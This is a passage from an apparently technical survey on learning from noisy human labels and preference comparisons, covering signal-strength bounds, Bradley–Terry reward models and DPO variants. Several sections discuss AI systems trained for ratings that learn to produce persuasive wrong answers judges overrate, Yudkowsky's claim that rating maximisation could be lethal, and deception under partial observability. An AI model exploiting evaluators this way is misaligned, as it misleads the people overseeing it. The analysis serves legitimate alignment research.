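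### Relative signal strength

Relative signal strength measures how clearly the noisy labels favour the right class at an example, compared with how clearly clean labels would. Write ηᵢ(x) for the probability that the clean label of x is i, and η̃ᵢ(x) for the probability that judges record i. The relative signal strength is

M(x) = minⱼ [maxᵢ η̃ᵢ(x) − η̃ⱼ(x)] / [maxᵢ ηᵢ(x) − ηⱼ(x)],

where 0/0 counts as infinity. For each class j, the numerator is the lead of the most common recorded label over j, and the denominator is the lead of the most probable true class over j.

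Suppose an image certainly belongs to class B, and judges record A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. B leads A by 0.3 in the recorded labels and by 1 in the clean ones, a ratio of 0.3. The ratio for C is 0.5, so M(x) is the smaller of the two, 0.3. If judges recorded C most often, the numerator for C would be zero, and so would M(x). Apart from ties, M(x) is zero exactly where the most common recorded label differs from the most probable true class.

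With two classes the formula reduces to

M(x) = (η̃(x) − 1/2) / (η(x) − 1/2),

or zero if this is negative. In the symmetric example, M(x) is 0.9 − 1.2d up to d = 0.75 and zero beyond, so the zero-signal region contains a quarter of all tasks. In the approval example, M(x) is 0.9 for right answers at every difficulty, while for wrong answers it falls to zero at d = 0.75. If half of the answers are right, the zero-signal region contains an eighth of all answers.

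Labels with zero signal can still carry information. On the hardest tasks in the approval example, a rejection is strong evidence that an answer is wrong, but a learner can use that evidence only if it knows the error rates. M(x) describes what a learner can get from the labels without knowing those rates.

### The lower and upper bounds

Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which M(x) exceeds some value κ on at least a share 1 − ε of examples. They assume nothing about the labels on the remaining share, ε. They measure a classifier by its excess error, which is its error rate on clean labels minus that of the best possible classifier.

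For any learning method, some problem of this kind gives an expected excess error of at least

(K − 1)/K · ε + a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n),

where n is the number of noisy labels. To prove this, they give every doubtful example the same recorded label and let the true class be any of the K classes. The recorded labels are identical in all K cases, so they cannot help the learner choose. If the cases are equally likely, any choice is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, and the method must do at least this badly in one of them.

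Noise-ignorant training simply picks, from some family of classifiers, the one that disagrees least often with the recorded labels. Its expected excess error is at most

ε + a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. V measures how flexible the family is, and the family has to include the best classifier for predicting the judges' labels. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for every classifier and every κ above zero:

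excess error ≤ share of examples with M(x) ≤ κ + (excess error in predicting recorded labels)/κ.

Where the signal is strong, a classifier that predicts the judges' labels well must also predict the true labels well. Elsewhere, the inequality uses the worst-case error.

With unlimited data, only the terms with ε remain. In the symmetric example, noise-ignorant training learns the wrong answer to every task beyond d = 0.75, so its error rate is 25%, which is the upper bound. A learner that knew which tasks had unreliable labels could guess on those and get 12.5% of all tasks wrong, which is the lower bound for two classes. The gap between the bounds is how much that knowledge reduces the error rate.

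### Why the bounds concern worst cases

A developer who knew that most labels beyond d = 0.75 were wrong could do better than guessing by reversing them. But the developer cannot tell from the noisy labels alone whether to reverse them, because a different case produces exactly the same labels as the symmetric example. In that case, every clean label beyond d = 0.75 is the opposite of the one in the symmetric example, and the flip rate there is 0.95 − 0.6d, which falls from 50% to 35% as tasks get harder.

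| What the learner does beyond d = 0.75 | Error in the symmetric example | Error in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the most common label | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Reverses the most common label | 0% | 25% |

The two errors add up to 25% whatever the learner does. The lower bound applies to the larger one, which is smallest when the learner guesses.

A developer who can rule out the twin, for example by assuming that judges don't improve on harder tasks, can reverse the labels instead. Peer loss relies on a similar assumption. It learned a perfect classifier in the approval example, where noise-ignorant training is wrong on 12.5% of answers. But the approval rates would be the same if those answers were right and judges often rejected them. Noise-ignorant training would then make no errors, and peer loss would be wrong on 12.5% of answers.

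Zhu and colleagues' result therefore means that any advantage the methods in earlier sections have over ignoring the noise comes from their assumptions. The methods may still be useful, but they can only be trusted as far as those assumptions can.

### When ignoring noise costs nothing

A problem is immune to label noise if the most common recorded label is the most probable true class at every example. The zero-signal region is then empty, and noise-ignorant training approaches the best possible classifier. Zhu and colleagues prove two exact conditions for this:

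- If the clean label of every example is certain, the problem is immune if and only if T(x) is diagonally dominant at every x.
- For immunity to hold whatever the clean class probabilities are, errors at each example must be equally likely for every true class and spread evenly over the wrong classes, and the correct label must remain the most common. The error rate may still vary from example to example.

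The second condition is strict because, when one class is only slightly more probable than the others, even a small bias among judges towards another class can change which label is most common.

With ten classes, the limit for evenly spread errors is almost 90%. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training a small network on handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 99.0% with clean labels, 95.3% with 75% of the labels wrong, and 84.9% with 85% wrong. At 90% wrong, where all ten labels are equally common, accuracy fell to 9.1%, about chance. At 95% wrong, it was 0.1% because the correct label had become the least common.

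For two classes, the second condition means that e₊(x) and e₋(x) are equal and below 50%. An error rate that rises with difficulty is therefore harmless in the long run if it is the same for right and wrong answers and stays below 50%. The symmetric example meets this condition up to d = 0.75. The approval example fails it as soon as d is above zero, although before d = 0.75 the failure affects only ambiguous answers.

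Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, had already worked out what happens with two classes when the rates differ. If e₊(x) + e₋(x) is below 1, the most common recorded label is right when

(e₊(x) − e₋(x)) / [(2η(x) − 1)(1 − e₊(x) − e₋(x))] < 1.

The condition allows a smaller difference in error rates the closer η(x) is to one half. This is why a learner in the approval example accepts any answer at d = 0.5 that has more than a 25% chance of being right. Cannings and colleagues also bound the excess error. If the condition fails on some examples, their bound has an additional term, the excess error of the best classifier for the recorded labels. Zhu and colleagues use relative signal strength to extend this approach to more than two classes, and add a nearly matching lower bound.

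Even when label noise doesn't change which classifier is best, a training method may fail to find it. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping classes, one with 90% of the examples and the other with 10%, and flipped 30% of the labels. As the data grew, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines came close to the lowest possible error rate, 7.0%, but linear discriminant analysis did not. That method uses the size and average of each class to place the boundary. The flips raise the recorded share of the smaller class from 10% to 34%, so the method puts the boundary in the wrong place however much data it has.

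Immunity also covers only decisions made at a cut-off of one half. A developer worried about harmful answers might accept only those with at least a 90% chance of being right. Menon and colleagues prove that when both classes have the same flip rate f(x), a clean cut-off of t corresponds to an approval rate of

t + f(x)(1 − 2t).

For t = 0.9, the approval cut-off is 0.86 where judges err 5% of the time and 0.62 where they err 35% of the time. If the developer used 0.86 everywhere, no answer of medium difficulty in the symmetric example would pass, since even answers that are certain to be right get only 65% approval. If the developer used 0.62 everywhere, easy answers with only a 63% chance of being right would pass. Only a cut-off of one half is the same at every error rate, so a developer who wants a stricter standard needs to know the error rates.

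### How much data weak signals require

The bounds above treat examples with a weak signal as if they had none. With enough data, though, a learner can get these right too. Zhu and colleagues therefore introduce a smooth margin condition, which limits how many examples have a weak signal:

share of examples with M(x) ≤ κ is at most Cκ^α + ε, for every κ above zero.

Here ε can equal the share of examples in the zero-signal region. A larger α means that fewer examples have a signal just above zero. Under this condition, the excess error of noise-ignorant training is at most ε plus a term that shrinks as n^(−α/(2 + 2α)), up to logarithmic factors.

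In the symmetric example, M(x) is at most κ when d is at least 0.75 − κ/1.2. The share of such tasks is 0.25 + 0.83κ, so α is 1 and the last term shrinks as n^(−1/4). Halving that term takes 16 times as much data. It would take only four times as much if every example outside the zero-signal region had a signal above some fixed level. The total error approaches 25% as n grows.

The excess error therefore depends heavily on the shape of the error curve. Suppose that the flip rate flattens out as it approaches one half and never exceeds it, so that M(x) is 0.9(1 − d)². The zero-signal region then contains only tasks at exactly d = 1, and the excess error goes to zero. But α is only 1/2, so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With a realistic amount of data, the two curves could look much the same.

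More data of the same kind also cannot help if developers use the model on harder tasks than those in the training set, because the theorems assume the same mix of tasks in training and in use. Suppose a model trained on the symmetric example is used on tasks with d spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Half of these tasks lie in the zero-signal region, so its error rate is 50%. If all the new tasks have d above 0.75, it is always wrong. The same model tested on the old mix of tasks would still have an error rate of 25%.

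### A test on human labels

To keep the network from memorizing individual errors, Zhu and colleagues take features from a network that has never seen the noisy labels. They use DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images, and fit a linear classifier to its features and the noisy labels with ordinary logistic regression. They choose the few settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels, so the method needs no clean labels.

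The table compares the result with the best earlier method for each set of labels. The "worst" labels for CIFAR-10 use a wrong label whenever any of an image's three workers gave one.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Linear classifier | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, official | none | 99.3% | |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17 to 18% | 98.7 to 98.8% | 97.4 to 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
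| CIFAR-100, official | none | 92.9% | |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 40% | 83.2% | 73.8% |

Much of the advantage comes from DINOv2. With features from a smaller network trained only on unlabelled CIFAR images, the linear classifier reached 87.8% on the worst labels, well below the earlier methods. Letting the noisy labels change the features lowers accuracy sharply. Using a smaller version of DINOv2, Zhu and colleagues got 91.1% on the worst labels with a linear classifier alone, but 67.4% after they trained the whole network too. With clean labels, the same extra training raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%.

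With good features, robust losses improved little on ordinary cross-entropy. On the worst labels, cross-entropy scored 95.7%, mean absolute error 95.6% and the sigmoid loss 96.7%.

To estimate relative signal strength, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the official labels and another on the worst labels, and used their predictions in place of η(x) and η̃(x). They conjecture that the zero-signal region contains at most 4% of images, even though 40% of the worst labels are wrong. Noise lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, which fits the estimate but does not independently confirm it, because the zero-signal region consists of the images on which the two classifiers disagree, so the two numbers measure nearly the same thing. The estimate also requires clean labels, which developers would not have for the tasks they are most worried about.

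### Would this work on harder tasks?

The CIFAR-10 result depends on the zero-signal region being small. People may mislabel a blurry cat, but most people recognise most cats. CIFAR-100 is harder for them, and for at least three of its classes the label people give most often is wrong. Label noise lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by almost ten points on CIFAR-100, with about the same share of wrong labels as in CIFAR-10.

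How errors are distributed matters more than how many there are. When Zhu and colleagues spread errors evenly over the wrong classes of CIFAR-10, the linear classifier was 99.1% accurate with half of the labels wrong. With Xia and colleagues' artificial noise, in which an image's features make some wrong labels much likelier than others, its accuracy was 93.4% at 40% noise and 74.7% at 50%. At 50% noise of this kind, a single wrong label can easily become more common than the correct one.

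The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of ε for judgements of AI answers. After training with the specialised reward, judges in the reading task approved 65% of wrong answers on average. For the average to be that high, at least 30% of the wrong answers must have had an approval rate above one half. The share would be exactly 30% if every judge approved those answers and half of the judges approved each of the others. About half of the model's answers were wrong, so ε would be at least 15%, nearly four times the estimate for CIFAR-10. The judges had only three minutes and the training set-up was faulty, so ε could be much lower for other tasks. It could also be higher, since 15% is a minimum.

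Good features may also be harder to get. DINOv2's features already separate cats from trucks before any labels are used, so the noisy labels are needed only to name the groups. A language model's features would similarly have to separate valid proofs from invalid ones. If they separate convincing answers from unconvincing ones more clearly, a linear classifier trained on human labels will probably learn that distinction instead. A later section discusses whether models can learn the right distinction from easy tasks and apply it to hard ones.

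### Errors on ambiguous tasks and errors on novel ones

Some mistakes in the zero-signal region raise the expected error rate more than others, although the theory so far counts every example there equally. If an answer has a 55% chance of being right, a learner that rejects it is wrong 55% of the time instead of 45%, so the excess error is 10 points. If the answer is certainly right, the excess error is 100 points. A zero-signal region that covers a quarter of tasks thus adds 2.5 points to the error rate if every answer in it has a 55% chance of being right, and 25 points if every answer is certainly right.

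Errors that peak on ambiguous tasks are therefore fairly mild, and Menon and colleagues show that they can also preserve the ranking of answers. They define boundary-consistent noise, in which error rates depend on a score that puts answers in order of their probability of being right. Three conditions have to hold:

- Both error rates are highest where η(x) is near one half and fall, or at least do not rise, towards either end.
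- The difference e₊(x) − e₋(x) never increases as the score rises.
- e₊(x) + e₋(x) is below 1 everywhere.

Answers with a higher approval rate are then more likely to be right. A developer can rank answers by approval without knowing any error rates, though one half may be the wrong cut-off for treating an answer as right.

Menon and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of human annotation, because people make more errors on intrinsically hard examples. By "hard" they mean close to the boundary between the classes. A long proof with a subtle gap is hard in a different sense, since it is certainly invalid and so η(x) is zero. If judges approve 65% of such proofs, the proofs rank above an easy answer with a 60% chance of being right, which gets 59% approval in the approval example. Boundary-consistent noise excludes this case, because under it judges cannot make more errors on an answer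 that is certainly right or wrong than on an ambiguous one.

Tasks that are novel or difficult for the judge often have definite answers, so an error on one loses the full 100 points. These tasks are also likely to become more common as developers apply AI systems to new problems, while ambiguous questions won't necessarily do so.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that ambiguous examples can still cause an error that no amount of data removes. If ρ is the highest value that e₊(x) + e₋(x) may take, every learner has an expected excess error of at least ρ/16 on some problem. Their proof uses three kinds of answer: certainly right, certainly wrong and ambiguous. With ρ = 0.4, the ambiguous answers could have a 62.5% chance of being right, with judges rejecting 20% of the right ones and making no other errors, or a 37.5% chance,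 with judges approving 20% of the wrong ones and making no other errors. Judges approve 50% of the ambiguous answers in both cases, so the learner has to guess whether to accept them. The answers that are certainly right or certainly wrong are anchor points, but they reveal only the error rates on those answers.

With ρ = 0.4, the lower bound is 2.5%. Im and Grigas also show that, given enough data, the excess error of noise-ignorant training is at most about 3ρ. They present the two bounds as matching because both are proportional to ρ, but the upper bound is 48 times the lower one, and above ρ = 1/3 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Relative signal strength gives a much sharper answer. If the symmetric example stopped at d = 0.7, ρ would be 0.94, yet noise-ignorant training would eventually make no errors.

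### Random errors and systematic errors

The same theory helps with a dispute about whether errors in human feedback are dangerous. In "AGI Ruin", an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of human ratings will therefore predict the errors too. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system that perfectly learned and maximized those ratings would kill the people who gave them.

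Some argue that biased ratings should make neural networks only slightly worse, because networks can learn well from very noisy labels. The usual evidence comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled handwritten digit, and a network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was above 85% with ten random labels for each clean one.

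The random labels are sometimes correct by chance. With 100 of them for each clean label, the correct digit gets about 11 labels out of 101 and every other digit about 10. Relative signal strength is then 1/101, which is still positive, so a learner should succeed if it has enough data. The theory also predicts roughly how much. With *a* random labels for each clean one, the signal is 1/(1 + *a*), and the upper bound stays the same if the number of clean labels grows in proportion to 1 + *a*. Going from ten random labels per clean label to 50 should therefore take about 4.6 times as many clean ones. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels at the lower ratio and 10,000 at the higher one, a factor of five.

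Another experiment used biased errors, with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. As one wrong digit became more common than the other wrong digits, accuracy hardly changed until that digit was about as common as the correct one, and then it dropped. The experiment stopped at this point, where relative signal strength reaches zero. It therefore shows that networks can withstand biased errors while the correct label is still the most common, but not what happens when people's most common answer is wrong. The noise also depended only on the digit's true class, so no image was harder to label than another image of the same digit.

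The reply is right that an error can be systematic without doing much harm. In the approval example at d = 0.5, judges predictably approve 35% of wrong answers. A model trained on their marks will learn this rate, but it will still reject every answer that is certainly wrong. Yudkowsky's argument depends on errors that are both predictable and more common than correct judgements on the same example. Such errors occur with the pine trees in CIFAR-100 and in the reading task, and more data makes a network more certain of the wrong answer on those examples.

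Yudkowsky's argument is also about maximizing ratings, while ε is an average over a fixed set of examples. Rolnick and colleagues assume that errors come from a random process, not an adversary. A system trained to get high ratings is somewhere in between, because training favours whatever answers judges overrate. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong but so persuasive that 99% of judges approve it, while right answers get 95%. A classifier that accepts these answers has an error rate of only 1%. But if a system generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest predicted approval, it will pick a persuasive wrong answer 63% of the time.

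This happens only if some wrong answers get more approval than right ones, which is a stronger condition than zero signal. In the approval example, no wrong answer gets more than 65%, so picking the answer with the highest approval is safe whenever at least one answer is right. The rough error rates from Wen and colleagues' reading task suggest that real judges can come close to this condition or meet it. The judges approved about 74% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones with the general reward, and about 48% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones with the specialised reward.

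## Preference comparisons and reward models

The judges in the previous sections mark one answer at a time. In RLHF, judges more often choose which of two answers to the same prompt they think is better, and developers fit a reward model to these choices. The usual statistical model of such choices allows for errors, but it assumes that judges err because the two answers are close in quality, not because both are too hard to assess.

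### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the standard model in 1952. It gives each answer to a prompt x a reward r, and judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Judges choose A 95% of the time if its reward is 3 higher than B's, 73% if it is 1 higher, and 50% if the rewards are equal. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all recorded comparisons.

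Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the predicted probability that a judge prefers one answer to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that comparisons determine rewards only up to such a constant, and only among answers linked by a chain of comparisons. Judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. Comparing two answers to a hard question therefore can't show whether either is good.

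The clean label is the better of the two answers. The flip rate is highest when the two answers' rewards are close, but it never exceeds one half, and it is the same whichever answer is better. Such data are therefore immune to label noise under the conditions in the previous section. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated Bradley–Terry errors in 300,000 comparisons. The errors reversed 33.6% of the labels, but the scaling trend found with perfect labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The errors are also useful. If judges always chose the better answer, their choices would reveal the order of the answers but not how far apart they are.

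*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". The approximation fails when a judge can't follow either of two long proofs. The judge chooses each proof half the time, even if one is valid and the other worthless, and a reward model fitted to these choices will rate the proofs as equally good.

### Comparisons in the running examples

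Suppose a judge compares a right answer with a wrong one by assessing each separately, with the error rates from the running examples. The judge picks the approved answer if there is only one, and otherwise tosses a coin. The judge then picks the right answer with probability 1 − (e₊ + e₋)/2. The table also gives the reward difference that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from these choices.

| d | Approval example: right answer preferred | Learned difference | Symmetric example: right answer preferred | Learned difference |
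|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.39 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 72.5% | 0.97 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.62 | 35% | −0.62 |

Comparisons work much better than single marks in the approval example, because judges prefer the right answer most of the time at every difficulty. The ranking reverses only if e₊ + e₋ exceeds 1, and keeping it correct does not require diagonal dominance.

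Real judges may not be much more accurate than chance. The rough error rates from Wen and colleagues' reading task imply that judges would prefer the right answer about 52% of the time after the model is trained with the general reward, and about 42% after it is trained with the specialised one. Judges who see both answers side by side might do better, since the differences between the answers can reveal a flaw.

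### Reliability and reward

The shrinking differences in the table are equivalent to a change in the judges' reliability, β(x):

P(A over B) = σ(β(x) [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]).

The standard model sets β(x) to 1 everywhere. Judges guess when β is zero and tend to choose the worse answer when it is negative. If β is 1 on the easiest tasks and right answers are better than wrong ones by the same amount at every difficulty, β falls to 0.21 on the hardest tasks in the approval example and to −0.21 in the symmetric one.

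The choices determine only the product of the judges' reliability on a prompt, β(x), and the reward difference. If judges prefer A 73% of the time, A may be better by 1 with β = 1, better by 4 with β = 0.25, or worse by 1 with β = −1. Collecting more answers to the same prompt does not separate the two factors, because β(x) multiplies all their reward differences equally.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers several annotators who share one reward function but have different reliabilities, some possibly negative. Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves the probability of the data unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the opposite goal. Comparisons can therefore separate annotators into two opposing groups without showing which group is right. If all annotators make the same errors on difficult tasks, they form a single group.

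The scale is also ambiguous, even if the sign is not. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that learns a mean and a standard deviation for every response. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the preferences unchanged. To fix the scale, the paper adds the probability that a response's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if the value exceeds 0 with probability 84% and exceeds 1 with probability 50%, the mean and the standard deviation must both be 1. The paper calls these probabilities anchors, but unlike anchor points, they don't require anyone to know the true class. If people supply the threshold judgements, the method recovers the average and spread of their opinions, but it does not remove an error they all share.

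### Direct preference optimization

As long as β(x) is positive, the reward model ranks answers to the same prompt correctly, but a low value still weakens training. The last step of RLHF maximizes the reward minus a penalty, λ times a measure of how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model π_ref. (Most papers write β for λ.) The best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

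π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/λ).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer, and λ is 1. The trained model then answers correctly 95% of the time with the reward difference of 2.94 learned on the easiest tasks, and 65% of the time with the difference of 0.62 learned on the hardest tasks in the approval example.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this formula for the reward:

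r(x, y) = λ ln [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If p is the probability this formula gives the recorded choice, the loss is −ln p. DPO makes the same assumptions about judges as the reward model it replaces.

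Two variants, cDPO and rDPO, assume that every recorded choice is reversed with the same probability ε. Their losses are

- cDPO: (1 − ε)(−ln p) + ε(−ln(1 − p))
- rDPO: [(1 − ε)(−ln p) − ε(−ln(1 − p))] / (1 − 2ε)

rDPO uses the backward correction from the section on anchor points. If judges would choose A 90% of the time and 20% of choices are then reversed, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. With unlimited data, DPO estimates the probability that judges prefer A as 74%, cDPO as 64% and rDPO as the correct 90%. cDPO limits overconfidence but moves the estimate further from the truth. rDPO removes the bias if ε equals the true reversal rate for every pair.

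When errors rise with difficulty, correcting for a fixed flip rate can make the learner more confident in wrong answers. In the symmetric example, the average flip rate is 0.35, and at d = 0.9 judges prefer the right answer 41% of the time. With ε = 0.35, rDPO adjusts this to (0.41 − 0.35)/0.30 = 20%, which moves the learner further toward the wrong answer.

### A flip rate for each comparison

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each comparison its own flip probability ε_x. Their method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), uses the loss

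−ln [(1 − ε_x) p + ε_x (1 − p)].

This is a forward correction. A comparison with ε_x = 0.5 has no effect on training, and when ε_x is above 0.5, training favours the answer that judges rejected.

A logistic regression predicts ε_x from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is under the language model, and their implied rewards. None of these features indicates which response the judge chose. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating this flip model and updating the language model.

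To test the method, Xu and colleagues generated a noise model from the same kinds of feature and reversed every pair to which it gave a score of at least 0.8. They adjusted the noise model to control the total share of reversals. FA-DPO itself could use only the length features. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset correctly after training:

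| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.22 | 61.77 | 58.63 | 55.43 | 51.87 |
| cDPO | 67.20 | 62.57 | 59.00 | 56.67 | 53.93 |
| rDPO | 70.13 | 65.90 | 61.70 | 56.87 | 47.67 |
| FA-DPO | 73.05 | 67.20 | 69.77 | 70.97 | 70.77 |

FA-DPO's advantage over DPO with 40% flips is very large, and it also appears with bigger models. Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.87% accuracy with FA-DPO and 64.96% with DPO. The quality of the generated text differed less. An AI judge preferred the trained Pythia model's responses to the initial model's 69.8% of the time after FA-DPO and 64.35% after DPO. FA-DPO was less accurate with 10% flips than with 40%, which is hard to explain, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

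The simulated noise suits the method unusually well. The threshold reversed every label in one region of the feature space and none in the rest. At 40% flips, a learner could infer the true preferences from the larger region, detect that the labels in the smaller region are the opposite of what those preferences predict, and locate the boundary partly from length. At 60% flips, the same procedure would presumably infer the reverse of every true preference. Errors that depend on whether a judge can follow an argument may have little to do with length, and they would increase gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 100%.

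Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO learns the same preferences as training on clean data if the flip probabilities are correct and none is exactly one half. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters if the preference model is already correct. Each proof assumes that one of the two models is correct, so neither covers training that starts with both wrong.

A sufficiently flexible preference model can reproduce the recorded choices with every flip rate ε_x close to zero, which would mean that judges are almost never wrong. The preferences and flip rates in this solution are each the best fit given the other, so alternating updates would not move away from it. FA-DPO can avoid this solution only through early stopping, the warm-up or limits on what each model can represent.

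*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces the flip model with a separate reliability weight for every comparison. With that many weights, the model could fit any data, so the method adds a penalty and assumes that most comparisons are reliable. That assumption may fail on the hardest tasks even if it holds for the dataset as a whole. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues estimate annotators' reliability and give more weight to comparisons on which annotators agree. Agreement is useful evidence that a label is correct on easy tasks, but not on tasks where most annotators are wrong.

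### Noise that depends on what judges compare

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested a wider range of errors on simulated robots. A program labeled pairs of short clips by comparing their true reward, and the researchers reversed 10 to 40% of the labels. They chose which pairs to mislabel at random or by some feature, such as how similar the two clips were. They trained on these labels with RIME, a method designed for random errors. Much like small-loss selection, RIME treats a label as suspect if it differs strongly from the reward model's prediction.

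These are the average rewards the robot earned on a running task (HalfCheetah):

| Which labels were reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model found closest | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A combination of the previous two | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Across three robots and eight kinds of feature-dependent noise, performance was worse than with random noise in 20 of 24 comparisons with 10% noise, and in 11 of 24 with 20%. Some kinds were easier to handle than random noise. For example, with 30% noise, a walking robot scored 625 when the errors depended on the force of its movements and 363 when they were random. Each figure averages only five runs, which often differed widely.

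RIME also lost its advantage over methods that make no allowance for noise. At least one of three such methods did better than RIME in 94% of cases on the running task, 63% on the walking task and 56% on a four-legged robot, an average of about 71%. If all four methods were equally good, RIME would be beaten 75% of the time by chance. The results therefore suggest that denoising brought no consistent benefit, but not that it did harm.

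Labeling errors can be almost harmless when the two options are nearly equal in quality. Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small vision-language model, mislabeled 45.8% of the pairs it judged of images showing a pole balancing on a cart. An agent trained on its labels still scored far better than one trained with the same amount of random noise (−201 against −2,237). Li and colleagues found that most of the errors were on pairs of similar images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. The larger 32B version mislabeled only 7%, but its agent did worse than one trained with equivalent random noise. That comparison rests on a single run.

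Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the opposite in text. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons of AI responses, and reversed 30% of the labels. Reversing labels on the pairs with the smallest reward differences nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing them on the pairs with the largest differences left it mostly intact.

The conflict probably arises because errors on near-ties do little damage if judges choose almost at random, but a lot if judges consistently choose the worse answer. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, as Li and colleagues did in their most harmful conditions. Reversing every label corresponds to a negative β(x), while a judge who cannot tell two images apart has a β(x) near zero.

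Wu also reversed labels at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 points. The average reward difference was more sensitive, and Wu estimates that it halves when 16% of labels are wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a similar pattern. If judges prefer A 90% of the time, 16% random reversals reduce the learned difference from 2.20 to about 1.2, but A still ranks first, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the labels are good.

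### Whether annotations measure preferences

All these methods assume that each pair has a better answer, or at least that each judge has a preference. In another experiment, Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They did not notice 91% of these swaps, and many explained why the rejected response was better.

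The swaps suggest that many of the preferences were weak, but they came after participants had chosen, so they do not show that the original choices were wrong. Participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If the participants and the dataset's labelers were equally reliable and erred independently, each group's flip rate would be about 33%. If they shared errors, the rate would be higher.

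Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for annotators who contradicted themselves. They found 44 cases in which an annotator had given the same response to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 57% of these cases to annotators having no real opinion and 32% to annotators constructing their preferences on the spot. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two equivalent requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

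The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that the inconsistency was not symmetric noise. But consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, since someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how people use the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves reward models.

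A richer noise model could not absorb all of these problems. A person with no opinion provides no information about values, so there is no clean label to recover, and better estimates of T(x) or β(x) would not help. A person whose opinion depends on the wording provides some information, so developers should treat the two cases differently.

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) also found plain mistakes. It compared the labels in the HH-RLHF data with the rankings of eight reward models. More than 25% of the labels agreed with three or fewer of the models, and about 7% agreed with none. When new annotators also rejected labels in this last group, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to clear labelling errors. The new annotators could also say that both responses were bad, and many did, especially for potentially harmful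 requests. A forced choice would have recorded those answers as preferences for one response.

People can also disagree because they want different things. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify distinct types of annotator. If response A beats response B in 70% of comparisons, every annotator may lean slightly towards A, or 70% may strongly prefer A while the rest strongly prefer B. Identifying the types requires rankings of at least three responses.

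### What evaluators can see and believe

Judges make some comparison errors because they see only part of what an AI system did, and developers could model this cause directly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a judge sees observations, forms beliefs about what happened, and compares expected rewards under those beliefs. If B is the matrix of beliefs and G lists the true total reward of every possible course of events, the judge's choices depend on B·G, whereas standard RLHF assumes they depend on G.

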